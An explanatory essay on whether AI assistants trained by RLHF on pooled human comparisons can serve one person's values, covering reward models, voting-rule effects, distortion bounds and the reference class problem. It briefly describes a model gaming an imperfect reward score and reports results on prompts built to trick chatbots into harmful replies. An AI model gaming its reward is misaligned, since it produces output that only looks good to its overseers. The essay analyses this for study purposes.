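# Can an AI system aligned by learning from many people serve the values of one person?

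## What it means to serve one person's values

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect judgements from many people about which of two answers is better, then train the assistant to give answers those people would favour. But an individual user may value something different from what most of those people preferred. Suppose two users ask, in the same words, how long their mother has to live with advanced pancreatic cancer. One wants the bare odds in the first line because they need to arrange leave from work, while the other wants to come to the odds gradually, with room to stop reading. If the assistant knows nothing else about them, it gives both the same kind of answer, because training has given it one default.

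Patients differ in this way. In *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer*, a study of what patients want from their doctors, one participant would continue chemotherapy if it had an 80% chance of working, and wanted to be told the number. Another "didn't want to delve too deeply into the subject matter". Some of the kidney patients in *Navigating prognostic uncertainty with H.O.P.E* asked for a direct and timely account, while others wanted the clinician to judge what they could bear to hear and when. All 15 patients and caregivers in the pilot study *How Do Patients with Life-Limiting Illness and Caregivers Want End-Of-Life Prognostic Information* wanted full information, but they differed on which information they needed. Over half asked about survival time, while others cared more about how a treatment would help or harm the patient. These studies are too small to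 show how common each preference is, but they show that no single default would suit everyone who asks.

### How a model learns from comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model at this stage completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the name, then continues with loosely related facts and scraps of web pages. After further training, a comparable model answers in two sentences and stops. In that further training, the model imitates good example answers, practises on problems whose solutions a program can check, and learns from comparisons. Engineers call the last part reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert credits it above all with the style of the answers. In his example, a user panics the night before a presentation.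 A blunt reply tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while a warm one first acknowledges the stress. The two users with the ill mother disagree about much the same choice between bluntness and warmth.

RLHF starts with pairs. A person reads a prompt and two answers to it, and marks the better one. From many such marks, developers fit a reward model, which is a second model that gives any answer a score. The link between scores and marks is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

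P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the probabilities. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy that developers infer from comparisons rather than an absolute measure.

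In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains in its summary of the method. The penalty is needed because the score only approximates quality, and a model trained hard enough to raise its score will produce answers that score well without being good.

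Practice differs from this outline in several ways. Some methods train directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. AI models now make many of the judgements because theirs are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. Written documents also shape the default. Anthropic has published a constitution for its model Claude that offers advice on hard trade-offs, such as how to balance honesty with compassion. The same document applies to both users, though they would strike that balance differently.

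The formula has no variable for the person comparing the answers. A developer who fits it to everyone's comparisons, without recording who made them, gets a pooled reward model, in which u(a) is one number for all users. If a beats b in 73% of comparisons, each person may waver between the two, or 73 people in 100 may firmly prefer a and the other 27 firmly prefer b. The pooled score is the same in both cases.

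### Choices, preferences and values

Whether such a system can serve one person's values depends first on what the marks contain. A choice is what somebody picked on one occasion. A stable preference is a leaning that would show up again if the same person faced the same options next week or saw them worded differently. A value is the reason behind the preference, and the person would stand by it on reflection. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) usefully defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". The first user in the opening case may pick the blunt answer tonight and may or may not pick it again on Sunday. In either case, the user might stand by the value of never having to wonder whether somebody is softening the truth.

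Comparison data usually record only which answer someone chose, because developers tend to discard how strongly the person preferred it, even when it was marked "much better" or "slightly better". Most of the choices also come from people other than the one the system is serving. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular models, and he lists as an open question whether judgements made at work carry over to the people who later use the product. For example, someone paid to compare two answers about a dying parent is probably imagining the situation.

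A choice can be weak evidence of a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier ratings. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Random choice would give at most 50%. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if slight preferences are partly noise.

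In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people compare AI answers and explain their choices. Four times each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One participant, who had chosen an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Participants may still have had a preference when they chose and later forgotten which text it applied to, and some of their explanations did fit the original choice. But if a person will defend either answer, there is little reason to build a system around their first choice.

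Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use sixty years of survey research to classify what annotators' responses may reflect. Some responses are non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but answer to be cooperative. Others are preferences formed on the spot from whatever seems salient, so a different wording would bring a different response. Others come from confusion about the question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their disagreement over the cancer answer is partly about the word. Each annotator could be consistent from week to week, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

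They allow that comparisons can still be useful. People probably do have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and someone who picks the same side in three contexts out of four has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. But they argue that before fitting a reward model to one person, a developer should find out whether that person has any stable preference on the matter.

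Getting from preferences to values is a separate problem, and measuring preferences better would not solve it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reasons. On their account, people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. Two annotators may both prefer a blunt answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. They would then disagree about a long, honest answer, and nobody could have predicted this from the first comparison. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise objects that developers have substituted preferences for values, and then treated those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

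Preferences can also be bad guides to what a person values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguishes the preferences people reveal through behaviour from those they would have if rational and informed, and observes that people often prefer things that harm them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may rest on false information or may have adapted to poor circumstances. A click on a link may not express what the person cares about. The informed preference is the better target, but nobody has observed it. A developer can count clicks and repeat a comparison, but somebody else always has to guess what a person would want after reflection.

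### The parts of one answer

A numerical example helps to show what "unlike the average" means. Suppose a survey asks people how strongly they would want survival odds in the first sentence of an answer, from 0 for not at all to 100 for as strongly as possible. The average is 60. Ana answers 85, which is 25 points above the average. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, divide an answer of this kind into four parts, here with invented numbers:

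| Part | Ana | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 60 | The average answer that people give to this question |
| Person signal | +5 | Ana's stable tendency to answer all questions higher than others do |
| Person-by-item signal | +14 | The stable remainder that belongs to Ana on this question |
| Noise | +6 | The part that would change if Ana answered again |

A single answer gives only Ana's total deviation of 25 points. A researcher can find the 5 by averaging her deviations over many questions, but has to ask the same question again to separate out the noise. Ana's stable position is 79, so her second answer might be 77 or 82. Over many people and questions, how closely the first and second deviations match shows how much of them is stable. A system that served Ana perfectly would aim at 79 and ignore the 6 points of noise in her first answer.

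The 14 points are person-by-item signal, the closest thing in this scheme to an idiosyncratic preference, and they matter more than the person signal. In one large survey that asked the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues found that the person-by-item signal had about 8.5 times the variance of the person signal. The person signal has no effect on comparisons. If Ana rates every answer 5 points higher than other people do, both answers in a pair gain 5 points and the gap between them stays the same. Any difference between Ana's choice and the typical one therefore comes from person-by-item signal or noise, and one mark isn't enough to tell which.

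The scheme also gives a strict test of whether a model captures anything about an individual. A model that predicts 60 for everybody will look accurate if most people answer near 60, even though it is 25 points off for Ana. Predictions can also have the right average and spread but be matched to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that the predictions for a question are shuffled among the participants, which leaves the average and spread unchanged but destroys the match with each person. Individual fidelity is how closely predictions match each person's own deviations from the item means. It tests only prediction, and Ana might still disown her stable answer of 79 on reflection.

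### Predicting, acting and deciding whether to act

Discussions of personalized AI often mix up three questions that need different evidence: whether a model can predict what one person values, whether it can serve that person better by acting on the prediction, and whether it should do so.

A model can know facts about a user and still misjudge when those facts should change its answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories, along with profiles and recent events from their lives. A language model answered each query twice, once with the nine most relevant pieces of personal information and once with none. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used their information 39% of the time and the answer without it 42% of the time, and the rest were ties. When the instructions told the model to use personal information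 wherever possible, participants preferred the personalised answer 35% of the time and the other answer 49% of the time. The researchers chose queries where the information substantially changed the answer, so these figures do not describe everyday use, where it may make no difference. Results also varied by model. Participants favoured the personalised answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but rejected those from Gemini 3.1 Pro by nearly two to one.

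An assistant can sometimes act well by asking a person what they want instead of predicting it. Participants in the kidney study recommended that clinicians ask patients how much they want to know. In the opening case, however, a frightened reader who is asked "Would you like the numbers?" may infer that the numbers are bad.

Predicting a user's wish accurately does not settle whether the system should act on it. A third user might want to hear that the mother will recover, and the assistant could predict that wish correctly and write a convincing but false answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on, rather than the user's preference as it stands. Those standards would rule out the false reassurance, but they help less with the first two users, who both want the truth and differ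 only over how to receive it. To override either wish for the user's own good, an assistant would need evidence of what that user would endorse on reflection, which comparison data do not contain.

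## How pooled comparisons become one ranking

When people disagree, a pooled reward model's score for an answer often differs from the average of how much they value it, because the comparisons don't record how strongly people feel.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but does not reach the reward model as input. When developers pool comparisons without names, the identity of the person is hidden context. So is a passing mood, or the instruction an annotator was following. If z stands for the person, u(a, z) is how much that person values answer a. The share of comparisons that a wins against b is then

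p(a, b) = share of people for whom u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting as half

The developers never observe u(a, z). They have only p(a, b), and from it they fit one score per answer, written û(a).

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read other advice than hear about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, the grant may decide whether they can afford to go. The numbers below are invented to fit that case:

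| | Aid information | Other advice |
|---|---|---|
| Value to higher-income users (80%) | 0 | 1 |
| Value to lower-income users (20%) | 10 | 0 |
| Mean value | 2 | 0.8 |
| Comparisons won | 20% | 80% |

Aid information is worth more on average, but other advice wins four comparisons in five. The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces that result when other advice scores about 1.4 points higher, so training pushes the chatbot towards other advice for everybody. The model has not learned what the minority values. It has not learned the average of what people value either, because a preference of ten points counted as one vote, the same as a preference of one point.

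The same outcome can occur when people sometimes make errors in their choices. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that person's own values. Higher-income users, who prefer other advice by only one point, then pick it 73% of the time, and lower-income users almost always pick aid information. Users still pick other advice in 58% of all comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers correctly, in order of their mean values, if people's departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others. The college case breaks the condition in this way, because values for aid information run from 0 to 10 and values for other advice only from 0 to 1.

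### The Borda count

With two answers, the learned ranking is a majority vote. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning against the answers in the set A:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) × Σ p(a, b), summed over every b in A

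The learned score û(a) is higher than û(b) exactly when answer a's Borda count, BC(a), is higher than BC(b). This theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of drawing each pair of answers from the set, and a score for each answer that the fitting procedure can adjust freely.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting stops when no small change to a score would make the recorded choices more probable. For each answer, that happens when the win rate implied by the scores equals the win rate in the data:

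average over b of σ(û(a) − û(b)) = BC(a)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry formula for two scores that differ by x. If the left side were smaller than the right, raising û(a) would improve the fit, and if it were larger, lowering û(a) would. Every answer is compared with the same set of answers, so the left side is the same increasing function of the score for all of them. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

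A rule of this kind favours answers that do fairly well against every alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet the medium summary ranks first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Two thirds of readers then get a summary they value at 1, although they value another length at 4.

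The Borda count also depends on which answers people happened to compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, there are two equally common types of user and three answers:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to half the users | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to the other half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean value | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If Z makes up 2% of the sampled answers, and X and Y share the rest equally, Y ranks first in the pooled scores. If Z makes up 4%, X ranks first, even though nobody's values have changed. X beats Z more often than Y does, so X's score rises relative to Y's when Z is sampled more often. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then looked for the same effect. Changing how often each option was sampled could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. Language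 models make the problem more likely because they tend to produce many near-copies of one answer, and the number of copies is a poor guide to what people want.

Halpern and colleagues describe two ways that actual training departs from the theorem. First, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, that ranks each answer by how many others it beats. Second, a real reward model cannot adjust each answer's score independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. In constructed cases, a model with this restriction ranks one answer below another even though every annotator preferred the first.

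### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version the model outputs a mean m(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and developers fit both by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

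where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads the probability over a fixed list of possible scores. In both, a wide distribution is a sign that something outside the recorded data affects how people judge the answer.

They tried the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of its pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the reward model received no labels distinguishing the two. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. With the mean-and-deviation version, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the method had detected two standards in the data.

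The researchers then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution, which penalizes answers that divide opinion. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. With this penalty, the version with a fixed list of scores did so 13% of the time. It agreed with annotators about helpfulness on 66% of test pairs, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

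The method is much less useful for serving one person. Even a perfect estimate that aid information is worth 0 to most users and 10 to some would not show which kind of student was asking. The distribution widens both when people consistently differ and when one person wavers, so its width alone does not distinguish the two. Penalizing disagreement suits harmful requests, but it would also steer the chatbot away from answers that a minority values highly.

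The estimate may be wrong even for the population. In the college case, an 80% win rate fixes only the ratio of the gap between means to the combined deviation, at about 0.84. A gap of 0.84 points with a combined deviation of 1 fits the data as well as a gap of 8.4 points with a deviation of 10. Either way, the normal version assigns other advice the higher mean, although its true mean is lower. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that pairwise choices do not identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, and that developers would need rankings of three or more answers to do so.

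### Which single score would be right

A system that must use one score for everybody needs a rule for combining different people's values. Shirali and colleagues narrow the options with a technical requirement. Because only gaps between values affect choices, a well-defined rule should give the same ranking if one type of user values every answer ten points more. An average meets this requirement, since the extra points raise every answer's score equally. A rule that scores each answer by the type of user who likes it least fails, because the extra points can change which type that is. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages meet the requirement, and they take equal weight for each person as the natural choice. Their proof concerns what comparisons can define, not whether averaging is fair to the people averaged.

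They then show why direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains directly on the comparisons, fails to recover the crowd's average values. In effect, DPO treats the crowd as one person who holds those average values. In the college case, that person would prefer aid information by 1.2 points and choose it 77% of the time. The actual crowd chooses it 20% of the time, or 42% if people choose with error. DPO fits the crowd's actual choices, so it infers that the average person prefers other advice. Its ranking also follows the Borda count.

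A better method of fitting the comparisons would not solve this. Suppose lower-income users valued aid information at 2 instead of 10. Its average value would fall to 0.4, and other advice would be better on average. But if people choose without error, the comparisons would still split 80 to 20. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under any continuous model of choice, developers cannot recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect.

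Slightly richer data help. If developers know that the same person made two of the comparisons, they can estimate how much values vary and partly correct DPO. If every type of user judges every pair, they can recover the average exactly. But with more than three types, any direct method that does this must discard the pairs on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues tested this approach on simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained only on pairs where the users agreed matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling.

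Developers could also record how long people take to choose, which gives information about how strongly they feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times let developers recover the population average from anonymous comparisons. But Ana may be far from even a correct average. To serve her, developers would need a reward model that takes the person as an input.

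### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get for users on average. They put each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number β for how closely choices follow values. At β = 4.6, a person picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, taken for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the college case, the ratio is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5.

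Their bounds, for large β and unlimited data, depend on whether training limits how far the model may drift from its starting point:

| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about β/2 | about β/2 |

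The exact form of the β/2 bound is (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)), which comes to 2.34 at β = 4.6. The upper bound for RLHF without a limit on drift is the square of that, or 5.5.

No method can avoid the loss entirely, for much the same reason as in the college case. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values that answer at 0 and everything else at slightly more than 0. With the right group sizes, every answer wins half its comparisons, so nothing in the data distinguishes the valuable one. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because wavering between two answers reveals that a person cares little about the difference, whereas someone who always picks the same one could care a little or a lot.

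Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It uses no scores and trains a language model whose answers no rival model would beat in more than half of comparisons, mixing several answers if necessary. But it doesn't improve the result in every case. In the college example, it would also give everybody other advice, because that answer wins 80% of the time.

The exponential figure for RLHF comes from a case where the pairs people judged differ greatly from the answers the model normally produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. Losses on real ratings can be much smaller than the bounds. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group.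 When the system knew which groups each person belonged to and could serve them differently, this distortion fell to 1.08. Their guarantee covers the average member of each group, and it is strongest where members share a favourite.

### Do individual users rank chatbots differently?

The same theory applies to chatbot leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and publishes one ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested how well such a ranking fits individual users. They took the 115 of 13,383 users who had cast at least 25 votes and ranked up to 20 models for each, using only that user's votes. They computed the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no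 relation.

The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo, a method from chess that adjusts both competitors' ratings after each contest. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

These users had submitted 59 queries on average, ranging from 25 to 380. At one vote per query and two models per vote, each of the 20 models appears about six times in an average user's record, and two or three times in the smallest. A win rate based on six appearances has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even users who agreed completely with the crowd would produce rankings that looked different from the crowd's.

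A rough calculation shows how different. As *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes in comparing other model rankings, the reliability of two rankings limits how strongly they can correlate. If all users had identical preferences, the correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones would be about √(V / (V + 0.25/n)), where V is the variance of the models' true win rates and n is the number of appearances per model. The table gives the result for three assumed spreads:

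| Standard deviation of true win rates | 25 votes | 59 votes | 380 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 15 points | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 20 points | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

At 59 votes per user, noise alone would lower a perfect correlation to between 0.44 and 0.70. That accounts for at least half of the gap between 1 and the observed 0.43, and possibly nearly all of it. A few very active users raise the average, so most of the 115 probably cast fewer than 59 votes. The calculation ignores ties and differences between opponents, but it still shows that 0.43 is weak evidence of real disagreement.

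The figure of 0.04 probably reflects the Bradley–Terry fitting more than the users. It comes from the same votes as the 0.43, so those votes do contain a preference that users share, and the Bradley–Terry fit failed to recover it. Bradley–Terry scores are unstable on so few votes, since a model that has won every comparison has no finite best-fitting score. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste and that Elo smooths each user towards the aggregate. But a user's Elo ratings start out equal and change only with that user's own votes, so smoothing would pull that user's ratings towards each other, not towards the aggregate ranking.

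Gârbacea and colleagues have some evidence that the differences are real. They predicted each user's Elo ratings from the topics and writing style of the user's queries, and the error was 35% lower than when they used the average ratings as the prediction for every user. But they tested this on only 18 users and chose the predictor's design based on its results for those same users. A more direct test would be to split each user's votes in half and compare the rankings from the two halves. If the two rankings matched each other no better than they matched the crowd's, there would be no sign of a personal ranking. Their main analysis does not include this test.

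Producing a good ranking for each person would take many more votes per person. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which pooled ratings of speech systems in Indian languages, it took about 100 raters for the ranking of just seven systems to stabilize.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of about 89,000 Arena votes and found that the votes disagree along language lines. The overall ranking gave the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only about 11% of votes, and separate rankings for each language did much better. Some of that improvement is probably overfitting, because they scored each ranking on the votes that produced it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. The data also do not identify voters, so they could not distinguish disagreement between users from inconsistency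 within a single user's votes.

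## Which group a person should be compared with

A reward model that takes the person as an input must still learn mostly from other people, because a typical user has supplied few or no comparisons. Its prediction for that user therefore depends on which other people it treats as similar. Philosophers and statisticians call this choice of comparison group the reference class problem.

### From a group to one member

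An inference from a group to one of its members usually has the form of a statistical syllogism:

1. A proportion p of the members of class F have property G.
2. This person is a member of F.
3. So the probability that this person has G is p.

The second step requires choosing a class, because everyone belongs to many. In 1876 the logician John Venn imagined John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, and asked how likely he was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and the class of people with consumption, and their survival rates differ. Each class gives a syllogism with true premises, but the two conclusions conflict, which cannot happen with valid deductions from true premises.

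Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, advised in 1949 using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Wesley Salmon later added that a class should be divided only by facts that change the proportion being estimated. If left-handed women want to hear their prognosis as often as other women do, splitting women by handedness only reduces the data. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, reviews these criteria and Alan Hájek's 2007 objections that Reichenbach left "reliable" vague and that classes cannot all be ranked from wide to narrow. For example, men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither contains the other.

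Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, retell a case of this kind. A thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Ten of the attendees were former scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if one counts him as an attendee, 33% as a Canadian and 10% as a former scout. Although Roth and Tolbert do not remark on it, these figures together show that Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must have been both a scout and a Canadian. Combining the classes gives an answer that no single class gives, though real survey data rarely allow such a deduction.

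Hájek also argued that every common interpretation of probability faces a version of the problem. Anyone who defines probability as a frequency has to specify the class in which it is measured. Someone who defines it as a personal degree of belief avoids that question but has to decide which facts about the world should constrain the belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) takes this second question to be the real difficulty.

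### Relevance and reliability

Suppose Ruth, a 66-year-old nurse who nursed her own dying mother, is now seriously ill. An assistant has to decide whether to give her a full prognosis. A survey has asked 10,000 other people whether they would want one, with these invented results:

| Class | People | Want full disclosure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 70% | 0.5 points |
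| Women over 60 | 2,000 | 62% | 1 point |
| Nurses among those women | 50 | 40% | 7 points |
| Those nurses who also nursed a dying parent | 3 | 67% | 27 points |

The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people. It shows roughly how far the percentage would move if the survey drew a new sample of the same size. Each row down the table covers people more like Ruth, but its percentage is less reliable. The nurses' figure is 22 points below that of all women over 60, or about three standard errors, so the difference is probably real. The last row is nearly useless because even if only 40% of such nurses wanted full disclosure, two or more in a sample of three would say yes about 35% of the time.

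A class can have a small standard error and still be unsuitable. The 70% in the first row is a precise estimate for everyone as a group, but it may be far off for Ruth.

Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Someone who accepts an error of 7 points would compare Ruth with the nurses and conclude that she probably does not want a full prognosis, while someone who accepts at most 2 would compare her with women over 60 and conclude that she probably does. Suppose also that 300 of the women over 60 had nursed a dying parent, and 75% of those 300 wanted full disclosure. Ruth belongs to this class and to the nurses, but the two classes support opposite conclusions, and only three people belong to both. Statisticians can also combine classes instead of choosing one, using a formula that weighs relevance against reliability.

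### Allport's objection and Hill's reply

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to all inferences from a group's rate to one person's chances, in a passage that *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, Allport argued, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. In his view, that delinquent is certain to reoffend or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which. Allport wrote that a person's chances are "determined by the pattern of his life" and that psychological causation is "always personal and never actuarial".

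Ten years later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered critics who said that statisticians have nothing to count because every patient is unique. Hill replied that if this were true, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical", because doctors also choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients. A doctor who relies on two or three remembered cases is using a reference class as small as the one in the last row of Ruth's table.

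Allport is right that 40% is a fact about 50 nurses. Ruth wasn't surveyed, and she may be quite sure of what she wants for reasons in her own life. But the figure is still useful if all someone knows about Ruth is that she is a nurse over 60. In that case 40% is a sensible degree of confidence, and it will be more accurate than 70% across many such women. Nobody knows everything that shapes a person's life, and Allport's argument doesn't provide a way to predict from partial knowledge without looking at other people.

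Hill is right that learning from other patients means treating some of them as alike, but he does not show which ones are alike, which is the whole difficulty in Ruth's case. He also assumes that the evidence comes from other patients, when some of it could come from Ruth. Whether experts or formulas make better use of the same facts is a separate dispute.

### Is there a true probability for one person?

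There may be no true probability for Ruth that better data would approach. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer could match Sam to people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, then add diet, exercise and other details. If the death rate converged as the matching became finer, the limit might count as Sam's own risk. Dawid finds no reason to expect it to converge, and little evidence that it does. Such evidence is hard to collect because fewer people match Sam with every added detail, until only Sam is left.

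Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and checking the forecasts against groups. If a forecaster gives each of many people a 40% chance of having some property, about 40% of them should turn out to have it. The same should hold in every subgroup that the forecaster could pick out with the information available. Two forecasters who use the same information and pass all such tests must agree more and more closely as the series of cases grows. But a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so the tests never determine a single forecast for Ruth. There is also no general method for producing forecasts that are guaranteed to pass.

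The forecasts also depend on what the forecaster knows. In the survey, one forecaster might know only age and sex and say 62% for every woman over 60. Another, who also knows occupations, might say 40% for the nurses among them and 62.6% for the rest. Both sets of forecasts match the recorded answers within the groups each forecaster can distinguish. Dawid advises using the more detailed information available, but warns that forecasts become harder to get right as the detail grows. In a footnote, he denies that objective individual risks exist.

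*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem, because probabilities are predictions that people construct with models. If no single number is the true one, two different numbers do not contradict each other. That may remove the philosophical puzzle, but the assistant still has to give Ruth one answer, and the two numbers lead to different answers.

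### Equally accurate models that disagree

Separating the nurses from the other women changes the forecast for 50 people by 22 percentage points, but it lowers the average squared error over all 2,000 women only from 0.2356 to 0.2344. A developer comparing the two forecasters by overall accuracy would see almost no difference, even though the choice between them determines what Ruth is likely to hear.

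In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) study this problem with models that make yes-or-no predictions. Their simplest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each, with 25 people in every combination. The correct prediction is yes when exactly one of the facts is true. A linear model, which adds up points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four linear models reach this limit, and each is wrong about a different group. Any two disagree about 50 people, and all 100 people could receive a different prediction if the developer picked another of the four.

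Marx and colleagues then looked for models that disagreed, using a dataset about criminal reoffending. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best but made a different prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the near-best models was used.

The more accurate two models are, the less often they can disagree. When they make different yes-or-no predictions about a person, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 5% error rates can disagree about at most 10% of people, while two with 30% error rates can disagree about up to 60%. People's choices between AI answers are noisy, so models that predict them are likely to have error rates closer to 30%.

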